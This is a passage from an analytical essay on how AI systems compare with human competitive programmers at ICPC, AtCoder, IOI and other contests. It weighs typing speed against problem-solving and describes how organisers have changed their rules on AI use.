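| E | 20 | 113 | 150 |
| G | 2 | 270 | 298 |
| C | 0 | – | – |

These times are counted from the start of the contest, so only the earliest are close to real solving times. Beijing Jiaotong University's six minutes on L must include reading, thinking, typing and submitting. The median team's time on L was 24 minutes.

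#### Gemini's ten problems

Google entered an advanced version of its model Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which worked remotely and started ten minutes after the human teams. Lin and Cheng (2025) report in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* that the model solved eight problems within 45 minutes and two more within three hours.

St. Petersburg needed 150 minutes to solve eight problems, and no team had solved more than four by minute 45. By then, all 139 teams together had solved only five different problems, or six by minute 55, which allows for Gemini's late start. So Gemini must have solved at least two of its eight before any team did.

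Typing explains some of this lead, but probably less than half. A 120-line program takes six minutes to type at 120 words a minute. If the champions' eight programs were about that long, typing them instantly would have saved at most 48 minutes. They would have finished the eighth problem at minute 102 at the earliest, still more than twice Gemini's time. Even this overestimates the saving, because two members of a team can think while the third types.

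The number of problems in progress at once probably matters more. A team has three people and one computer. Lin and Cheng describe several Gemini agents that each propose a solution, run and test their code, and then build on all the attempts. If Google ran such a group on every problem from the start, 45 minutes is the time Gemini took on the slowest of the eight problems, not the total for all eight. Gemini could then have been slower than the fastest team on L, D and F and still have finished far ahead on all eight combined.

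Gemini's final rank depended on speed. The University of Tokyo also solved ten problems, but its total time was 1,116 minutes to Gemini's 677. Gemini's total would have been 777 minutes on the teams' clock, which would still have won the tie-break and put it in second place.

Typing could account for nearly the whole margin here. If Tokyo had saved six minutes on each of ten problems solved in sequence, its total would have fallen by 6 × 55 = 330 minutes to 786, and that is the most typing could be worth. Gemini also lost time to wrong answers. A commenter in a Codeforces discussion started by jonathanirvings (2025) counted 17 Gemini submissions for its ten problems, which could mean up to 140 penalty minutes. Tokyo had one rejected program, which added 20 minutes.

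Gemini was fast but solved fewer problems than the champions, St. Petersburg. It solved its tenth problem with about two hours left but failed on the other two. St. Petersburg solved both of those and missed only problem C, which Gemini solved. The students solved their last two problems at minutes 255 and 298, long after Gemini's last solution.

#### Problem C

Problem C is the clearest case of the second kind of win. Four teams each submitted one program for it, and the judge rejected all four. Gemini solved it within the first half hour.

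The problem asks how to set a network of ducts so that liquid fills a group of reservoirs as quickly as possible. Each duct can be open, closed or partly open, so there are infinitely many settings. Gemini's solution gives each reservoir a priority, a number that sets how much the flow into it counts. For fixed priorities, a standard technique called dynamic programming finds the setting with the largest weighted flow. By the minimax theorem, the priorities that minimize this largest weighted flow also give the best rate that every reservoir can reach at once.

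A made-up example with two reservoirs shows why. Suppose one setting sends 6 litres a minute to the first reservoir and 1 to the second, and another sends 2 and 5. Mixing the settings in a ratio of three to five gives both reservoirs 3.5 litres a minute, and no other mixture gives the worse-off reservoir more. If the first reservoir's flow has weight w and the second's has weight 1 − w, the two settings have total weighted flows of 1 + 5w and 5 − 3w. The larger of these is smallest at w = 1/2, where both are also 3.5.

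The second approach suits a program because the quantity to minimise is bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point. A program can find that point with a ternary search, which compares two positions in the range, discards the outer third next to the worse one, and repeats. Gemini nested several of these searches, one for each priority it had to set.

A ternary search takes a few lines to write. The teams had most of five hours, and faster typing wouldn't have given them the idea of using priorities.

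#### OpenAI's twelve

OpenAI's system solved all twelve problems. According to the OpenAI researcher Mostafa Rohaninejad, quoted in Willison (2025), GPT-5 and an experimental reasoning model both wrote solutions, and the experimental model chose which to submit. The system's first answer was right on 11 problems, and it solved the hardest on the ninth submission. GPT-5 answered 11 problems correctly, and the experimental model solved the last.

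Like Gemini's result against Tokyo, this one would have been decided on time if the organisers had left out problem C, because OpenAI and St. Petersburg would then have tied on 11 problems. St. Petersburg's total time was 1,478 minutes. OpenAI's eight rejections would have added at most 160 minutes to its total, so it would have lost only if it had submitted its 11 accepted programs after an average of about two hours, which is unlikely. Commenters in the Codeforces discussion noted that its submissions came close together.

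One person found it suspicious that OpenAI's system had solved problem C, which no human team solved, before the easy problem L. Another replied that OpenAI could have run a copy of the system on each problem in parallel. In that case, the order of the answers would depend only on how long each one took, and a few minutes' difference between C and L wouldn't be strange.

### Five problems in Tokyo

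Typing speed mattered about as little in the algorithm final of AtCoder's World Tour in July 2026 as it does in any contest of this kind. Psyho, who followed the final on X, described AtCoder's on-site problems as extremely heavy on thinking and relatively easy to implement. Some finalists expected to struggle. In AtCoder's *Algorithm Finalists* (2026), one of the 12 aims to solve at least one problem, and another hopes to "reach a positive score". The player ksun48, second in the season's ranking, wanted to "Lose gracefully to LLMs."

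OpenAI's system had no internet access. Borys Minaiev, an ICPC world champion who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said on the livestream that it consisted of a model comparable to GPT-5.6 and a small harness for using more computing power during the contest. The times below come from The Decoder, and the points come from AtCoder.

| Problem | Points | OpenAI's system | Human finalists |
|---|---|---|---|
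| A | 900 | within about an hour | solved |
| B | 900 | within about an hour | solved |
| C | 1,500 | within about an hour | nobody |
| D | 2,500 | after about three hours | solved |
| E | 2,500 | after D | nobody |

OpenAI's system scored 8,300 points. The best human, tour1st, scored 4,300, which must have come from problems A, B and D, since no finalist solved C or E. The 4,000-point margin therefore came entirely from C and E, and the system would have won by the same number of points if it had submitted them in the last minute of the contest.

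The system was faster on the easier problems. After two hours it had solved three problems, while no finalist had solved more than one. D is more interesting, because it is the one very hard problem that both sides solved. If the contest had been only A, B and D, the system and tour1st would have tied on points, and time and penalties would have decided the winner. The system had made several failed attempts on D and E by the two-hour mark. Tour1st would have won by finishing all three problems in under about three hours, and could not have finished them in under two.

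The three hours also suggest that these systems have changed. In OpenAI's own tests on earlier competitions, everything had typically been solved in under an hour, according to Minaiev, who called D and E significantly harder than any AtCoder problem the team had seen. Psyho thought AI had moved past the stage where it either finds a solution quickly or is completely helpless. Models now seem to take longer on harder problems, over a range of several hours, much as people do. On a three-hour problem, typing time is negligible for both.

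Minaiev added that six months earlier OpenAI couldn't have solved most of these problems. Typing speed can't explain that change, because the models available in January 2026 could already write code much faster than any finalist.

### IOI 2026

In August, nearly 400 contestants from more than 90 countries and regions met in Tashkent for IOI 2026. Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026) reports that Xu Qiwen, a student from Nanjing, won with 498.27 points. NVIDIA's system scored 535.4 out of 600 in an unofficial, unsupervised run.

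The margin of 37.1 points is less than half of one problem, and the system still missed 64.6 points. The total score doesn't show when the system earned its points or whether any came from subtasks that no contestant solved. Ficek and colleagues do describe how the system turned speed into points. They fine-tuned it on solutions by GLM 5.2, partly because that model scored higher than the alternative while writing about 86,000 tokens per answer instead of 120,000. Shorter answers let the system produce more candidates before the deadline. The researchers also let their model propose several tokens at a time, which doubled output from 346 to 699 tokens a second on each GPU but lowered single-attempt results by 0.6 percentage points.

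Most of that extra output went into the last round, in which the system wrote 1,000 candidate programs per problem and could submit only ten. To choose the ten, it wrote 50 programs to generate test inputs and others to check that the inputs were valid. It kept 100 valid inputs and ran every candidate on them. Then it wrote a scoring script based on the problem's subtasks and submitted the ten candidates with the highest scores.

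No contestant could do this in five hours, because typing 1,000 programs of 120 lines at 120 words a minute would take 100 hours. So the NVIDIA result is in a sense a win through speed, but a different kind of speed from the one that limited Dębiak. The system needed to write enough programs that some were right, and to test them well enough to find those, but it didn't need to write any one program quickly.

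GPT-6 Astra got full marks on the same six problems in Vals AI's benchmark, which allows a more direct comparison. It averaged about 32 minutes per problem across three olympiads, about a third of the time contestants get, and it worked as a single agent, so its speed didn't come from running parallel copies. The problems were already public when Vals AI ran the test, though, so an official contest would be better evidence.

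### Codeforces ratings

A rating, unlike the result of a single contest, seems to measure performance over many rounds. It also partly reflects speed, because most Codeforces rounds award fewer points for a problem the later it is solved, so two contestants who solve the same problems can finish far apart in the standings.

Published ratings for models are hard to compare because testers used different rounds, numbers of attempts and amounts of computing power, any of which can move a rating by hundreds of points. A commenter in the Codeforces discussion recalled that o3 had reached about 2700 in December 2024, and the three 2026 models in the Solvita tests had ratings between 2700 and 2850 when they worked alone. That small difference probably understates how much models improved, since in the same period OpenAI's systems went from narrowly missing a bronze medal at IOI to beating every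 finalist in Tokyo.

The human finalists in Tokyo had AtCoder ratings from 3019 to 3797, with an average of 3380. These ratings are not directly comparable to a model's Codeforces rating, because the two sites rate different populations on different problems.

Ratings will also soon stop being useful for the best systems. A contestant who always finishes first has no finite rating under the usual formula, and by July 2026 OpenAI's system was finishing first against the strongest field AtCoder could assemble. In September 2025 a commenter on Codeforces offered a $100 bet that within a year an AI would beat the player tourist in three out of ten top-division rounds. Ten months later OpenAI's system beat tourist, the top-ranked finalist, in Tokyo. One contest is weaker evidence than ten rounds, but the prediction looks reasonable.

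### Objections to the record

Competitive programmers have raised several complaints about these results, and some are better than others.

#### Company-run and sponsored events

OpenAI sponsored the AtCoder finals that its own system won. The sponsorship is unlikely to have affected the result, since an automatic judge decides whether each program passes. The problem set doesn't seem to have favoured OpenAI either, because problems D and E were harder than the company expected.

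A company has much more influence over which results the public hears about. Google and OpenAI announced their ICPC results on 17 September 2025, 13 days after the contest. If either system had solved only four problems, the company might not have announced it. But AtCoder advertised the Tokyo match as Human vs. AI and offered an extra 600,000 yen to a winner who beat the AI, so a loss by the AI would have been as public as OpenAI's loss to Dębiak a year earlier. This sponsored exhibition is therefore better evidence than the ICPC results, and much better than a company's tests on past contests. Lin and Cheng say that a similar version of Gemini also reaches gold level on the 2023 and 2024 ICPC finals, but those were internal studies on problems that had long been public.

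#### What the organisers checked

ICPC confirmed that Google's submitted solutions were complete and accepted, but Lin and Cheng state that ICPC's review did not cover the system or the process that produced them. One person in the Codeforces discussion wondered whether DeepMind employees had used Gemini as a tool. Substantial human help is implausible, because the helpers would have had to solve eight problems in a period when 139 of the world's best student teams together solved six. Light help, such as a person picking which program to submit, is harder for outsiders to rule out.

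OpenAI's system made 20 submissions for 12 problems and St. Petersburg made 21 for its 11, so neither made the thousands of submissions that another commenter worried could let a system learn the hidden tests. ICPC's judge also doesn't reveal which test a program failed.

Accounts differ on whether OpenAI and the students competed under equal conditions. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025) reports OpenAI's statement that it worked under the same conditions as the students, with the same PDF of problems, five hours and an official judge. Ticong (2025), in *OpenAI and Google DeepMind Outshine Students at World's Top Coding Contest*, adds that the hardware was identical. But a commenter in the Codeforces discussion quotes a press release saying that OpenAI "was not limited by the more restrictive Championship environment".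 These accounts could both be true if the judge tested all programs on the same machines but OpenAI's system wrote its programs elsewhere. Even then, conditions would differ greatly, because each team of three students had to share one computer.

#### Undisclosed computing power

NVIDIA reported using up to 760 GPUs. For OpenAI's run in Tokyo, Minaiev mentioned only a small harness to scale computing power. Without a hardware figure, nobody can work out what the win cost or whether a customer could repeat it. The figure also matters for the claim about speed, because one copy of a model solving a problem in three hours is a very different result from ten thousand copies doing so.

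The objection that the public can't use the winning models was stronger in 2025. After the ICPC results, a commenter complained that the most expensive public version of GPT-5 had spent more than 40 minutes on the first problem of a top-division Codeforces round without solving it. One user's bad experience isn't a measurement, but it shows why people doubted that they were getting the model that won. By contrast, the model in Tokyo was comparable to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI was due to release that week, and GPT-6 Astra got full marks on the IOI problems at an average cost of $6.50 per problem.

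#### Too few problems

The four live contests since the start of 2025 had 29 problems in total: six at each IOI, 12 at the ICPC in Baku and five in Tokyo. With so small a sample, a system can get a perfect score and still have a noticeable failure rate. Assuming its results on different problems are independent, a system with a 94% chance of solving each ICPC problem would solve all 12 nearly half the time. With an 80% chance on each Tokyo problem, it would solve all five about a third of the time.

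The human results are just as noisy. Tour1st was the top human in Tokyo with a rating of 3381, almost exactly the average of the 12 finalists, and had given "Reach Top 11" as a goal. When most finalists solve one or two problems, the order depends heavily on who happens to find the idea for a third. A repeat with five new problems might easily have a different human winner with a higher score.

A human probably wouldn't win it overall, though. Tour1st's 4,300 points would have won in Tokyo only if the system had missed at least two of the five problems, and by the end of 2026 the leading models were stronger than the one OpenAI brought to Tokyo. The small sample is a better reason to doubt claims about speed. Rough solving times for both sides are public for only a handful of the 29 problems, and Dębiak's bottleneck should matter most on the easiest of those.

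More data may come from the 2026 ICPC World Finals, which were scheduled for 15 to 20 November, according to Dubai Media Office's *Dubai to host landmark 50th anniversary edition of the ICPC*. There seems to be no published AI result from them as of early December. If a company announces one, the system's time on each problem will be more informative than the number it solved, provided it started at the same minute as the human teams. Those teams regularly solve the easiest problem in under ten minutes, so comparing times on it would finally show how much faster the AI is when both sides know what to write.

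## Reading the results of optimisation contests

Optimisation contests are the best available test of the typing argument until someone times both humans and AI on easy problems. Dębiak was talking about one of these contests when he called humans bottlenecked. Nobody can compute the perfect answer, so contestants spend hours trying variants of one program and can use any time they save to try more. In an algorithm contest, extra time doesn't help a contestant who doesn't know the method.

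### Fifty deliveries out of a thousand

AtCoder runs 10 to 18 Heuristic Contests a year, each with about 1,000 participants. The short ones last about four hours and the long ones one to two weeks. *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) turned 40 of these contests into a test for AI systems.

One of the 40, from November 2021, is about food delivery. The program receives 1,000 orders, each with a restaurant and a destination on a square map 800 units wide. It must choose 50 of them and plan a route that starts and ends at the office in the centre and visits each chosen restaurant before its customer. The courier can carry any number of meals at once. A route of length T earns 10^8 / (1000 + T) points, and the score is the total over 100 test cases. The program has two seconds for each case. There are about 10^85 ways to choose the orders, and each choice allows about 10^143 valid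 sequences of stops, so the program cannot check them all.

A good first idea raises the score far more than tuning does. Delivering 50 random orders one at a time takes a route of about 54,000 units, which scores about 1,800 points per case. A better plan is to choose only orders with pickup and delivery points near the office, collect all the meals on one loop and deliver them on a second. About 50 of the 1,000 orders should lie entirely inside the central square 380 units wide, and two loops through it would take very roughly 5,000 units, scoring about 16,700 points. After that, shortening the route by 100 units adds only 1.7% to the score.

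Contestants often find these smaller gains with simulated annealing. The program makes a random change to its plan, such as swapping one order for another, and keeps the change if the route gets shorter. Early on it also keeps some changes that make the route longer, so that it doesn't get stuck, but it does this less often as time runs out. If checking a change takes two microseconds, the program can try a million in two seconds. A programmer who halves the checking time gets two million tries and a higher score.

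### The work loop

Contestants repeatedly think of a change, code it, score the new program and decide what to adjust. AtCoder gives them a generator for test inputs and a tool that draws the program's output, so they can do most of this without submitting anything.

Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* estimates that in four hours a person can revise a program at most a dozen times, while an AI can revise it about 100 times. Each revision therefore takes the person at least 20 minutes and the AI about 2.4 minutes. The table breaks down these times for a 20-line change, using the typing and output speeds from earlier sections. Scoring a program on 50 inputs takes about ten seconds on a large machine, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

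| Step | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Writing 20 lines | 1.2 min | 4 s |
| Scoring on 50 inputs | 10 s | 10 s |
| Everything else: finding the idea, reading the results, deciding | 18.6 min | 2.2 min |
| Whole round | 20 min | 2.4 min |

If typing were instant, the person could complete 13 rounds instead of 12. Even if every round meant retyping a 120-line program, instant typing would allow only 19. So the model completes more rounds mostly because it spends less time thinking about each one.

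The World Tour Finals also make everyone wait at least five minutes between submissions, which allows about 120 in ten hours. A person who needs 20 minutes a round will rarely be held up by this. A model that takes 2.4 minutes a round finishes about two programs for each submission it can make, and a system that writes a thousand has to choose which to submit. Both sides can still score programs on their own inputs while they wait, so the rule doesn't slow their trials.

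### What more trials are worth

Imajuku and colleagues tested how much repeated attempts help by giving the same models different amounts of time. They report scores on AtCoder's performance scale, which mostly runs from 0 to 3500, with the average human contestant at 1260. In the first condition, a model gave one answer, with a few extra chances to fix errors such as a failed compilation. In the second, it revised its program for four hours and saw its scores after each attempt.

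| Model | One answer | Four hours of revision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 769 | 1217 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 832 | 1352 |
| o4-mini | 841 | 1520 |

All three went from well below the human average to near or above it, without any change in the model. O4-mini wrote more than 100 programs per problem in its four hours.

They then built ALE-Agent, a harness for this kind of contest, around Gemini 2.5 Pro and tested it on ten of the problems. The basic version revised one program at a time and scored 1167. Adding expert hints about techniques such as simulated annealing raised the score to 1264. Adding a wide search, which takes the most promising program so far and writes 30 variants of it at once, raised the score to 1879 and the cost per problem from $11 to about $100. The full agent wrote around 1,000 programs per problem.

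So the hints added 97 points and the wide search added 615. The split is approximate, because the version with hints also got three turns to work out each change, and a wide search produces different ideas as well as more attempts at the same one. But this is still the best evidence that making more attempts raises the score.

Trying more variants also has diminishing returns. If the variants' scores were independent draws from a bell curve, the best of 12 would on average be 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 would be 2.5 above and the best of 1,000 would be 3.2 above. A person whose variants averaged 1.6 standard deviations better could therefore match a thousand attempts with a dozen. Real variants build on earlier ones, which makes extra trials more valuable than this, provided the plan they build on is good.

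ALE-Agent did much better on the short contests (2285) than on the long ones (1474). Imajuku and colleagues attribute the gap to the more sophisticated solutions that people devise when they have weeks. That is plausible, but some of the gap may arise because the agent had only four hours for every problem, while people in the five long contests had more than eight days.

### The live contests of 2025

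On 18 May 2025, ALE-Agent competed live in AtCoder Heuristic Contest 047 and came 21st among more than 1,000 people. It had come 154th in the previous contest.

According to Sakana AI's account of contest 047, its agent replaced a slow score calculation with an approximation based on the Poisson distribution, a formula for how often rare events occur. It also gave its simulated annealing a more varied set of changes to try, which helped move the agent from 82nd place to 21st. The final program was more than 770 lines long and would take a person about 46 minutes to type at 100 words a minute. That is nearly a fifth of a four-hour contest, so fast writing was an advantage here.

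Despite its speed, the agent sometimes failed to fix bugs, repeatedly went over the time limit because it underestimated how long its code would take to run, and kept polishing parts of the program that barely affected the score.

The ten-hour final took place in Tokyo two months later and had one problem, *Group Commands and Wall Planning*. A program has to move robots on a grid to their destinations, using commands that can move a whole group at once. Before the first move, it may add walls and assign the robots to groups. According to heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025), OpenAI's model was comparable to o3, and Dębiak had hardly slept during several competitions over three days. Government Technology's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions* (2025) gives the final scores as 1,812,272,558,909 points for Dębiak and 1,654,675,725,406 for the model, a lead of about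 9.5%.

The model led for most of the ten hours, but Dębiak, the winner, found another improvement at the end and the model didn't. The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals* reports that the model started strongly, briefly lost the lead and regained it before Dębiak overtook it at the last moment.

The model wrote code faster than Dębiak but lost. If it had only needed more trials, it should have pulled further ahead as the hours went by. Most likely, its later variants had stopped helping much while Dębiak's still did. A poor overall plan seems hard to overcome on this problem. A wall that stops one robot in the right place also blocks other robots, so a program with the wrong layout is hard to repair through small changes. This explanation is an inference from the rules and the order of events, since none of the three news reports compares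 the two programs, but it fits the habits Sakana AI saw in its own agent that spring.

### What ALE-Agent found in contest 058

ALE-Agent beat all 804 human participants in Contest 058, a four-hour contest held on 14 December 2025, according to Sakana AI's *First AI Agent to Win a Competitive Optimization Programming Contest*. It made its first submission after two hours and immediately took first place. It then traded the lead with the contestant yosupo, and led from about two and a half hours in until the end.

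By then the agent used newer models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and called them 4,773 times, or about once every three seconds. The run cost about $1,300, including $1,000 in model fees.

In this problem, some machines make apples and others make those machines, and the program has to decide which to upgrade, and in what order, over 500 steps. The problem setters expected contestants to choose the broad plan with a greedy method (one that always takes the option that looks best at that moment) or a similar search, then refine the details with simulated annealing. ALE-Agent followed the same outline but added two things.

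It called the first trick "Virtual Power", which gives machines that aren't running yet a value as if they were, so that a greedy method can choose them in time. In a simplified, invented version of the problem, an apple machine makes one apple per step, and a builder adds one apple machine per step. With ten steps left, buying an apple machine yields 10 apples, while buying a builder yields 9 + 8 + … + 1 = 45, because the first machine it adds works for nine steps, the next for eight, and so on. A greedy method that counts only the next step's apples values the builder at zero and never buys it.

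The second addition was three large changes for the annealing stage. Small changes alter one step of the plan or swap two. Moving the main investment from one series of machines to another takes many small changes, and the program tends to reject them because most make the plan worse until the last one is in place. ALE-Agent's large changes used the greedy method to rebuild a big part of the plan, so the program could evaluate the whole switch as a single change.

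Yoichi Iwata, who oversees these contests at AtCoder, said the result exceeded the setters' expectations. But he pointed out that yosupo, the human runner-up, had used large changes too. A person could therefore find the central idea in the same four hours. Iwata thought ALE-Agent's advantage came from rebuilding with a varied greedy method.

Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, had expected it to be hard for language models. He was impressed by the annealing method and attributed the win to an overwhelming number of trials combined with the models' reasoning. He also thought people were still better at the greedy part, where a contestant has to learn how the problem behaves from experiments.

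It is hard to tell how much of the agent's success in contest 058 came from its ideas and how much from the number of trials, because it seems to have found its ideas by trying a great many things. Sakana AI says it doesn't yet know which parts of the agent's design mattered most. The models had also improved since May, and the agent spent about 13 times as much per problem as in the benchmark, so either could explain its rise from 21st place to first.

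One win also makes the agent look better than it was. Its results across several contests gave it a virtual rating of 2592, which would rank it 66th among active users.

### Two days in July 2026

The 2026 final ran over two days, which gave people more time to think, and Understanding AI reported that the organisers had chosen a problem designed to help humans succeed. OpenAI's system still won, by a margin Dębiak described as complete demolition. It won the algorithm final the next day.

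AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) states that the five-minute wait still applied and that nobody could submit between 22:00 on the first day and 08:00 on the second. The break lets people sleep, but a system that kept testing programs overnight would gain ten hours of trials. AtCoder also tested only each contestant's last submission and ranked contestants on new inputs. The new inputs matter when one side can try far more variants, because the best of a hundred provisional scores is partly luck, and testing on new inputs removes that luck.

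Most of the change since 2025 probably came from better choices about what to try. OpenAI's model could already write code far faster than Dębiak in 2025, but it lost to him. More computing power may also have helped, but OpenAI hasn't said how many programs its systems wrote in either year's optimisation final, so nobody outside the company can tell how much each factor contributed.

Dębiak guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match the system's score, but stressed that this was hard to predict. If he is right, the winning solution was within human ability given more time. If the finalists had needed three days on top of the two they had, the system would have been 2.5 times as fast. GPT-6 Astra writes a finished program about 16 times as fast as a person types it, so even if the true figure is several times higher than 2.5, the lead over the whole task would be smaller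 than the lead in typing. The work loop predicts this, since a person spends most of each round deciding what to try next.

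## Deciding what a timed contest or coding test still measures

A fast solving time used to be good evidence of skill, because people without the skill couldn't achieve one. The person who finished both parts of an Advent of Code puzzle in 3 minutes 54 seconds in 2021 had perhaps 80 seconds for anything other than reading and typing. Only someone who knew the standard techniques and had practised them for years could find two methods in that time. Organisers and employers could therefore measure the time and infer the knowledge and practice from it.

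A fast time does not show that a contestant is skilled once anyone can paste the problem statement into a model and submit the answer. It still shows how long it took to get an accepted program, but not whose knowledge produced it. In *Reflection on CMIMC Programming*, Mark (2026) looks back on three years at a contest run by a Carnegie Mellon University club. In 2024 Mark read up on optimisation algorithms the day before and came second. In 2026 Mark's team came first with AI-written code that the team did not understand, so the higher rank does not show that Mark had become a better programmer.

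### Advent of Code's leaderboard

Advent of Code used to award points for speed, but only to the first 100 people to solve each part of a puzzle. The first received 100 points, the second 99, and so on down to 1 for the hundredth, according to Advent of Code (2024).

The maximum score in 2024 was 5,000 points, from two stars a day over 25 days. The leader finished with 3,025, an average of 60.5 points a star, which is equivalent to placing 40th or 41st every time. The person in 100th place overall had 655.

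Under this rule, a few fast entries can greatly reduce other people's scores. If 30 people submit a model's answer to every puzzle before any unaided person finishes, the best unaided solver gets at most 70 points a star, and anyone who would otherwise have come 71st to 100th gets none.

Some of the fastest entrants in 2024 completed both parts of a puzzle in under a minute. Even an expert needs more than two minutes to scan a 500-word statement and type a 30-line program. The early puzzles are shorter, and prepared code helps, so a very fast first part is weak evidence that an entrant had help. But on a hard day, a person working alone can't read and solve both parts in under a minute. The leaderboard recorded only times, so we can't tell from it which entrants with fast but plausible times had help.

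Eric Wastl removed Advent of Code's global leaderboard in 2025, after ten years. He writes that it was one of the largest sources of stress for him, for the infrastructure and for many users. Some people flooded the site with traffic to disrupt it, and many others wrongly concluded that they were worse programmers because their times didn't compare. Wastl doesn't list AI among his reasons, though people often blame it for the removal. AI probably discouraged more users by filling the top places with times nobody could match, but Wastl describes trouble that had been growing since 2015.

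He advises against using AI to solve the puzzles, comparing it to sending a friend to the gym on your behalf. He also warns that code written to get a fast time often looks nothing like code that would pass a review, so even an honest fast time was evidence of a rather specialised skill.

The Advent of Code (2026) site still has no global leaderboard. Private leaderboards remain, and Wastl lets the people who run them decide whether members may use AI. That can work among colleagues or friends, who know each other and have little to gain by cheating.

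### Banning AI on trust

Contests that depend on a public ranking need the same rules for everyone. Codeforces published its rule in September 2024 in *Rule Restricting the Use of AI*, a post by its founder, MikeMirzayanov (2024). Contestants may use AI to translate the statement, complete syntax and write routine code such as input handling. They may not give a model any part of the problem to get a solution, or ask it to repair a rejected program.

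To enforce the rule, MikeMirzayanov relies on a method older than language models. If two contestants submit matching code that wasn't public before the round, Codeforces treats the match as evidence of cheating. This catches people who copy the same answer, but a model can write a different program for each person, and a careful cheat can rewrite the program. A reply in the same discussion, apparently from the organisers, says they cannot strictly enforce every rule online. They also can't tell whether a contestant has a team of friends in the room.

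One contestant's change in rank gives a rough idea of how many people Codeforces catches cheating. Ink65536 (2026) writes in *Goodbye 2025* that their rank in that round rose from 3141 to 3017 after the site removed a batch of entries. This means that 124 people, about 4% of those ranked above ink65536, were removed. Ink65536 assumes that all 124 used AI, but a change in rank can't show that, because people also copy from each other. The count also leaves out cheaters who weren't caught.

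AtCoder's October 2025 rules for its algorithm contests are stricter (AtCoder, 2025). Contestants may use generative AI only to translate the problem statement, and anyone using a chatbot must give it a prescribed prompt that forbids it to do anything else. They may not use AI to summarise the statement, diagnose a bug, complete code or convert a finished program from Python to C++. Contestants may use code they generated before the contest and may search the web, but not with a search engine's AI mode.

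AtCoder bans code completion, although completion might seem to save only typing. *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC, ARC and AGC* (AtCoder, 2025) explains that the company could not draw a clear line between acceptable and unacceptable suggestions, and that a sophisticated one may appear without the contestant wanting it. AtCoder threatens to suspend accounts, block groups of users and take legal action, but it also says that competitive programming has always relied on integrity. In *Atcoder's way to prevent generative AI* (April 2026), the contestant xhsy20231024 reported finding hidden text in a problem statement that would make AI-written code recognisable. The hidden text would catch only people who paste a statement without looking at it.

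An AI ban that relies on contestants' honesty is easy to run, and it keeps a contest open to anyone with an internet connection. It probably works tolerably well where people compete for fun, and much less well where a rating can help someone get a job. It mainly harms honest contestants, who lose places to cheaters the organisers don't catch.

### Supervision and separate rankings

Supervision fixes most of this, so a time from a supervised contest still means roughly what it did in 2021. AMT's *2025 AIO Rules and Requirements* (2025), for the Australian informatics olympiad, requires schools to hold the contest in a controlled environment with face-to-face supervision. The European Junior Olympiad in Informatics brings its contestants to one place and gives them workstations. EJOI's *Contest Rules* for 2026 include sections on cheating and on quarantine, which at an olympiad means keeping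 contestants away from people who have already seen the tasks.

Supervising a contest requires rooms and staff, which a website can't provide for thousands of people every week. A common compromise is an online qualifier followed by a supervised final. The final exposes anyone who can't solve problems unaided, but by then they have already taken an honest contestant's place.

Organisers can also admit AI and rank it separately. AtCoder entered OpenAI's system in its 2026 finals as an exhibition. VerifyThis, a contest in which teams prove that programs are correct, awarded a prize for the most impressive use of AI alongside its usual team prizes, according to its *Latest Awards* (2026).

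AtCoder is moving in this direction for its optimisation contests. It used to allow AI for ideas and code, and banned only automated loops, in which a model repeatedly improves a program using its scores. But AtCoder's *Planned Changes to the Generative AI Rules for AHC* (2026) reports that some ordinary chat services now run such a loop by themselves after a standard prompt, so a contestant could break the rule without knowing it.

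AtCoder banned AI in its short optimisation contests from 29 August 2026, with exceptions for translation and some named code-completion tools. In *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs* (2026), AtCoder explains that solutions in these contests are much longer than in algorithm contests, and that writing them entirely without completion would be too burdensome. In effect, AtCoder has decided to rank contestants on finding and testing ideas rather than on typing.

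For its long contests, AtCoder plans a Human Only division and a With AI division. Human Only still depends on trust, although people who want to use AI will have a legitimate place to do so. The With AI division's problem is money, since ALE-Agent's winning run in contest 058 cost about $1,300 and few hobbyists would pay that for one contest. AtCoder is therefore considering an official AI service with a fixed credit limit for every contestant, once models are cheap enough.

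Even with equal credits, the result would depend partly on work done before the contest. ISUCON is a Japanese contest in which teams have eight hours to make a web service faster. The blogger laiso (2026), in *ISUCON2026をClaude Codeが優勝したらしい*, writes that the 2026 winner, a former chief technology officer known as kawasy, ran Claude Code for the whole eight hours without intervening. Other teams also used coding agents heavily. Kawasy had spent more than three months on the harness, testing it on past problems and on new ones made for the purpose. It included a tool that used the score history and the time left to decide when to stop. The contest measured the harness, which was the product of kawasy's skill and several months of work. An AI division can therefore still rank people, but more for their preparation than for what they do during the contest.

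### Problems that resist agents

The remaining option is to set problems that models can't solve, which AtCoder has already tried. When AtCoder wrote its first AI rules, models could solve about half the problems in its beginner contests, according to its *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC Due to the Rise of Generative AI*. The company tightened the rules in November 2024 but exempted its hardest series, the Grand Contests. *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC and ARC* (2024) explains that AtCoder planned to include only problems there that AI could not solve.

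It then withdrew an exemption for the upper division of its middle series because AI could by then solve many of the easier problems, according to AtCoder's *Generative AI Rule Changes Regarding ARC Div. 1*. After AI disrupted Grand Contest 073, the series' administrator, maroonrk, apologised to the participants and proposed banning AI from future Grand Contests, but kept that contest rated because no rule had forbidden AI. The ban was in force by October 2025, so the plan to stay ahead of the models had lasted less than a year.

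#### The ICFP contest of 2026

The ICFP Programming Contest, which accompanies an academic conference on functional programming, gives teams three days and lets them use any tools. In 2025 the winning team used an AI system to speed up a solver it had written by hand, according to a team member's post for Sakana AI (2025). Royalty (2026) writes in *I'm running a programming contest* that the organisers of the July 2026 contest wanted to avoid one that someone could win by leaving an agent in a loop for 72 hours, so they invented a programming language called littleman and wrote a textbook for it.

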